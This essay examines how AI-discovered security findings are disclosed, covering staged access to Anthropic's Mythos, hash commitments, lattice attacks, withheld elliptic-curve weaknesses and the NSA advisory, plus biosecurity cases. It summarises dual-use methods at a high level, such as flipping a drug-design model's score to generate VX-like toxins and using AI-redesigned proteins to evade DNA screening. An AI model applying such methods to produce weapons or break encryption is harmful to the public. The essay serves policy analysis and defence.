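Staged access lets selected defenders use a new capability before everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but at first limited its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Attackers then know that the capability exists, that wider access is probably coming, and that the testers' accounts are worth stealing. They may also build a substitute. During the dispute over GPT-2's release, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that holding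 the model back was futile.

Full publication reveals the method, but it also lets outsiders check the claim, which they can't do with a fingerprint or a press release. Some claims are easier to check than others. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that when an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverers can release the code and let anyone watch it recover secret keys. If an attack only makes codebreaking somewhat faster, experts may have to study a proof and check that it proves the right statement.

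### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it made its claim public but staged access to the model. The partners in Project Glasswing could search their own products and open-source software for flaws before similar models reached attackers. Anthropic promised them and the other participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, enough for 5,000 searches like the one of OpenBSD, which cost $20,000. It also gave $4 million to organizations that support open-source software.

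The $100 million went mainly toward finding flaws, while the $4 million went to a community of often unpaid programmers who would have to fix many of them. Large partners can pay their own engineers to write patches, so the imbalance is smaller than 25 to one, but it was a problem from the start. In April fewer than 1% of the flaws had patches. This was partly because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, Anthropic had experts check each report by hand before sending it, to avoid overwhelming the software's makers with unconfirmed reports.

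Anthropic's June count of more than 10,000 serious flaws includes all those discovered, whether or not they had been repaired. Mozilla's 271 patches are the clearest evidence of repairs, but Mozilla is close to the best case because it has a large security team and automatic browser updates. Other software makers had probably repaired a smaller share of their flaws.

The eleven partners Anthropic named are all headquartered in the United States, and ten are large companies. None is a hospital, a power company or a small software maker. The additional organizations, of which there are more than 40, build or maintain critical software, so that group would exclude the clinics and probably the hospital's laboratory supplier. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply through a separate program.

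Two reasons support this selection. The clinics run browsers and operating systems that the partners make, so they benefit from the partners' patches without seeing the model. Each additional member would also have increased the risk of a leak, and an online group got in through a contractor's access on the day of the announcement. But nobody in the program had a particular reason to search the clinics' booking software or the laboratory system for vulnerabilities.

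Anthropic's verification program gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocked requests. On October 6 Anthropic expanded the program and divided it into three levels of access. The weights of GLM-5.3, a roughly comparable Chinese model, had been public for more than five weeks by then, so a small security team outside Glasswing could download them before it could apply to Anthropic under the new rules.

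### Proving that one holds a secret

The digital fingerprints that Anthropic published for some of its withheld reports are an example of what cryptographers call a hash commitment.

A hash function is a procedure that turns a document of any length into a short, fixed-length string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-3, which Anthropic used, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the document, or to find a second document with the same string. The commitment has three steps:

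```
April:           Anthropic publishes   h = SHA-3(report)
After the fix:   Anthropic publishes   the report
Anyone:          computes SHA-3(report) and compares it with h
```

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each fingerprint with a link to the document by the end of the 135-day confidentiality period. If the document's fingerprint matches the published one, Anthropic had the report in April and hasn't changed it since. The published fingerprint for the flaw in the virtual machine monitor has 56 characters, each with 16 possible values, so there are 16^56, or 2^224, possible fingerprints.

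Publishing the hash of a short report would be unsafe, because an attacker could guess the report. Suppose it contained only a product name, a file and a line number, and the attacker could list 1,000 products with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each. A computer that hashes ten million reports a second would try all billion possibilities in 100 seconds and find the one whose hash matches. Adding a long random number to the report prevents this, as does committing to a full report whose exact wording nobody could guess.

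A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the flaw is serious or that an AI model found it. A dishonest company could publish the fingerprints of 100 guesses and later reveal only the five that were right. Readers can catch this by keeping a list of the fingerprints and asking about any that the company never explains. Until the company discloses the flaw, attackers learn nothing from the fingerprint itself, but the text around it may reveal something, as it did with the virtual machine monitor.

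### The lattice papers

In late 2026 Anthropic published one set of findings in full and withheld another, both about the cryptography that keeps internet traffic private. Most of today's systems depend on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, an older system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its factors, and elliptic-curve systems rely on a different problem that allows much shorter keys. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, but nobody has built one yet. NIST has standardized replacements to resist such a machine, called post-quantum cryptography. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions.

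Anthropic had already published attacks of this kind. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in use. A flaw is easy to avoid while a scheme is still a candidate, and Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could not be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was just choosing its new standards.

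On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices themselves. Three support the security of certain lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. A simplified example shows how large the improvement is, and how little it may help an attacker. For a problem of size n = 1,024, compare

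```
exponential:        2^n         = 2^1024
quasi-polynomial:   n^(log₂ n)  = 1024^10 = 2^100
```

The second number is far smaller, but a machine performing a trillion steps a second would still need about 40 billion years to complete 2^100 steps.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its initial assessment that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards. Goldwasser (2026) adds in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need quantum resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems, and that it doesn't improve any known attack that uses ordinary computers against mainstream lattice systems. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and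 is a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this was a good finding to publish. Attackers can't use it without a machine that doesn't exist, while designers can use it now to choose safer key sizes. But publishing it did cause confusion. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, describes how a separate and more urgent warning followed almost at once, and many readers thought the two were the same story.

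### The findings that stayed secret

The second set of findings had been secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations began in the summer.

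The public first heard of the matter through a news report. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the November 30 report in The Information, which said that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies supported the call. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that the NSA did not specify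 which systems were affected.

Outsiders began working out the attack the same day. The NSA's guidance listed cryptographic methods that operators should look for, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that some of them are widely used to protect websites. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) compared the list with the agency's earlier recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the officials mentioned no advance in quantum machines.

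This was an inference, and others urged caution. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA usually approves only one method in each family, so a method's absence from the approved list doesn't mean that it is weak. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed, and he told readers to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. His post, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), was a much broader warning than Valsorda's. By December 5, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) was already discussing how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumors were true.

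An attacker who followed all this learned that a weakness existed and then got a plausible idea of where it was, although nobody had leaked the method. The officials could hardly have avoided this, because an operator with thousands of machines can't replace everything at once and has to know what to replace first. Any guidance precise enough to be useful also gives attackers a hint, as a patch does. Vaguer guidance would have revealed less to attackers but helped fewer defenders. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that even the guidance they gave left many readers unsure what to do.

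On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of the story in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

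They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. A rival who knew the dates could work out roughly which model made the discovery and how long it took, and so estimate C, the cost of repeating it. Rivals could still learn from the statement that two companies had succeeded independently, which makes it more likely that a third can.

### Whether the NSA asked for a pause

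*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a December 3 New York Times article based on unnamed sources. The Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

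The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and on December 8 the NSA pushed back on the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It is still fairly likely that officials made some such request, because two news organizations reported it from their own sources. The officials may have meant something narrower than "pause" suggests, such as moving the work to a more secure place. Chen's instruction to OpenAI's staff fits either version, and Chen could also have given it without a government request.

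Goldwasser welcomes confidential disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond, but she argues against slowing such research. Cryptography is trustworthy because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. Nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause would mainly delay the people who report what they find.

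The best reply to this is the officials' fear of theft. Nobody can steal a method that hasn't been worked out, and a company that turns a suspected weakness into a practical attack may be doing work an adversary would otherwise have to do. That reply is persuasive for the last steps, such as writing efficient code that recovers real keys, but much weaker for the search itself, because without the search companies would have kept their old schedules. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own encryption several years from now and have moved the date to the first half of 2027.

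### Why a warning may lead attackers to store data

Someone who can't read an encrypted message today can copy it and wait. The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this. The decision rule explains why a bare announcement can encourage it. Suppose an intelligence service could record a foreign ministry's encrypted traffic for $10,000 a year, and a year of it would be worth $500,000 even if the service could read it only a decade later. Recording is worthwhile if

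```
chance of decrypting it in time > 10,000 / 500,000 = 2%
```

A service that put the chance at 1% would not bother recording. If the December announcements raise its estimate to 20%, a year of recording is worth $100,000 on average, ten times its cost. The service only has to expect that somebody will eventually publish, sell or leak the method. It doesn't need to know which weakness the companies found or employ any mathematicians.

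The announcements also give it a reason to record now, because the ministry's new traffic will be much less useful to a thief once the ministry has switched to post-quantum cryptography. Large states were probably recording already because they expected quantum computers. The news matters more to smaller states, and to any state deciding how many more targets to cover.

A cryptographic weakness is worse than an ordinary software flaw in one respect. A hospital can fix a software flaw by installing a patch, but new encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. If the hospital switches in June 2027 and an attacker started recording in December 2026, the attacker keeps about seven months of traffic. Card numbers in it will soon expire, but a patient's genetic test will still be sensitive in 50 years.

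Digital signatures are different, because attackers gain nothing from them until they can forge them. Valsorda therefore advises organizations to protect confidential traffic first, though he now considers signatures urgent too. CoinDesk, which Tsai quotes, reported that the owners of four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the currency's first year, moved their coins to more secure types of address within hours of the warning, apparently in response. They needed no details, because safer addresses already existed and moving the coins took minutes. The hospital may need years to make the change, because its encryption is built into scanners and refrigerator controllers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the episode has shifted attention to agility, the ability to replace one method with another without rebuilding the system.

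### Two cases from biology and chemistry

Researchers outside computer security have faced the same choice with weaker defenses. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a test that Fabio Urbina and colleagues prepared for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. Their company's drug-design model normally penalized molecules that were likely to be poisonous, but for the test they made it reward toxicity. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

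They described the idea and the result but did not publish or make any of the molecules. Much of what they used, including data on toxicity, was already public, so a skilled chemist could have repeated the test after reading one sentence about it. The chemist would still have had to make, store and release the poison, and the predicted toxicity might have been wrong. No patch exists for a poison, so publication mainly helped by alerting other drug developers, who could restrict access to their own models. Publication was also an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because some readers would not otherwise have thought of reversing the score.

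Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found a problem that could be fixed, and handled it more as a software company would. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous protein. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, published in Science in October 2025, describes how the team used open-source AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins. The tools produced more than 70,000 variants with altered sequences that might still work, and the screening software missed many of them. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

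The team first warned the software's suppliers and helped them improve it. After the update, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The team published only after the update, and it left out the most sensitive data and code. Researchers who want the withheld material apply to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, which checks who they are and what they intend to do. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is, so applicants can get what their project needs without getting everything.

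This arrangement lets other scientists check the work without giving the details to every reader. It depends on IBBIS judging applicants well for many years, and IBBIS can't recall a file once an approved user has copied it. The published paper also confirmed a remaining gap, since roughly 3% of variants still escaped.

The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to these findings and those from computer security.

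| Finding | Could attackers get it anyway? | What they would still need | Is there a fix? | What the finders released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaws found with Mythos | Increasingly, with open-weight models | Usually an exploit | Yes, within days or months | Fingerprints and a few hints |
| Lattice attack | Perhaps, with a frontier model | A vast quantum computer | Larger keys or other methods | Everything |
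| Withheld cryptographic weaknesses | A few strong groups could | The method | Yes, but replacement can take years | Existence |
| Toxic molecules | Yes, with mostly public tools | A laboratory and a means of release | No | The idea and the result |
| Redesigned proteins | Yes, with public tools | The DNA and a laboratory | Yes, with few suppliers to update | Results for all, details on application |

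The withheld cryptographic weaknesses are unusual because a fix was already available when they were found. A bank can install ML-KEM without knowing what is wrong with its old encryption, whereas a software maker has to know where a flaw is to repair it. Publishing the attack method would therefore help attackers enormously and most defenders hardly at all, which is a strong reason to publish only the warning.

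### Openness and secrecy

Advocates of openness can argue that secrecy never keeps everyone equally uninformed. Between the summer and December 2, employees of at least three AI companies, government officials and probably some of their suppliers knew that widely used encryption had a problem, but the hospital didn't. If a spy in one of those organizations also learned of it, the spy's government could prepare an attack while the hospital had no reason to prepare a defense. Secrecy leaves all the uninformed defenders exposed, and a leak then informs only well-connected attackers, who are often the most dangerous.

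How much this matters depends on what defenders do with a warning. Suppose 20 groups could exploit a cryptographic weakness if they knew the method, and 100 organizations are open to attack. If the discoverers keep silent, four groups obtain the method through leaks and each can attack all 100 organizations, which makes 400 possible attacks. If they issue a public warning without details, more groups search and six obtain the method, but some organizations have replaced their encryption by then. With m the number that have done so, the warning reduces the number of possible attacks if

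```
6 × (100 − m) < 4 × 100,   so   m > 33
```

So the warning helps if more than a third of the organizations act on it in time. If only ten act, the warning raises the number of possible attacks from 400 to 540. If the secret would never have leaked, silence would have been better in either case. These figures are invented, but they show why a discoverer should find out how fast defenders can act before deciding how publicly to warn them.

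The best argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone, so when nobody yet knows how bad a weakness is, a discoverer can wait a month and still publish. The argument is strongest where no fix exists, as with a new poison, or where a fix would come too late to protect past data, as with messages an attacker has already recorded. Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication could still help the many weaker attackers, even if the strongest states would find everything anyway.

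Delaying disclosure is a good policy only if the delay ends. Under Anthropic's 135-day limit for software flaws, the maker knows how long it has to write a patch, and the public knows it will eventually see the evidence. The joint statement on cryptography sets no such date. One reason may be that no date is obviously right, since ten years from now some old machines will still use elliptic curves and some of the messages that attackers have recorded will still be worth reading. But cryptographers can't test a weakness they haven't seen, so until the companies publish it, everyone outside the briefings has to trust them and the government that the new standards don't share it.
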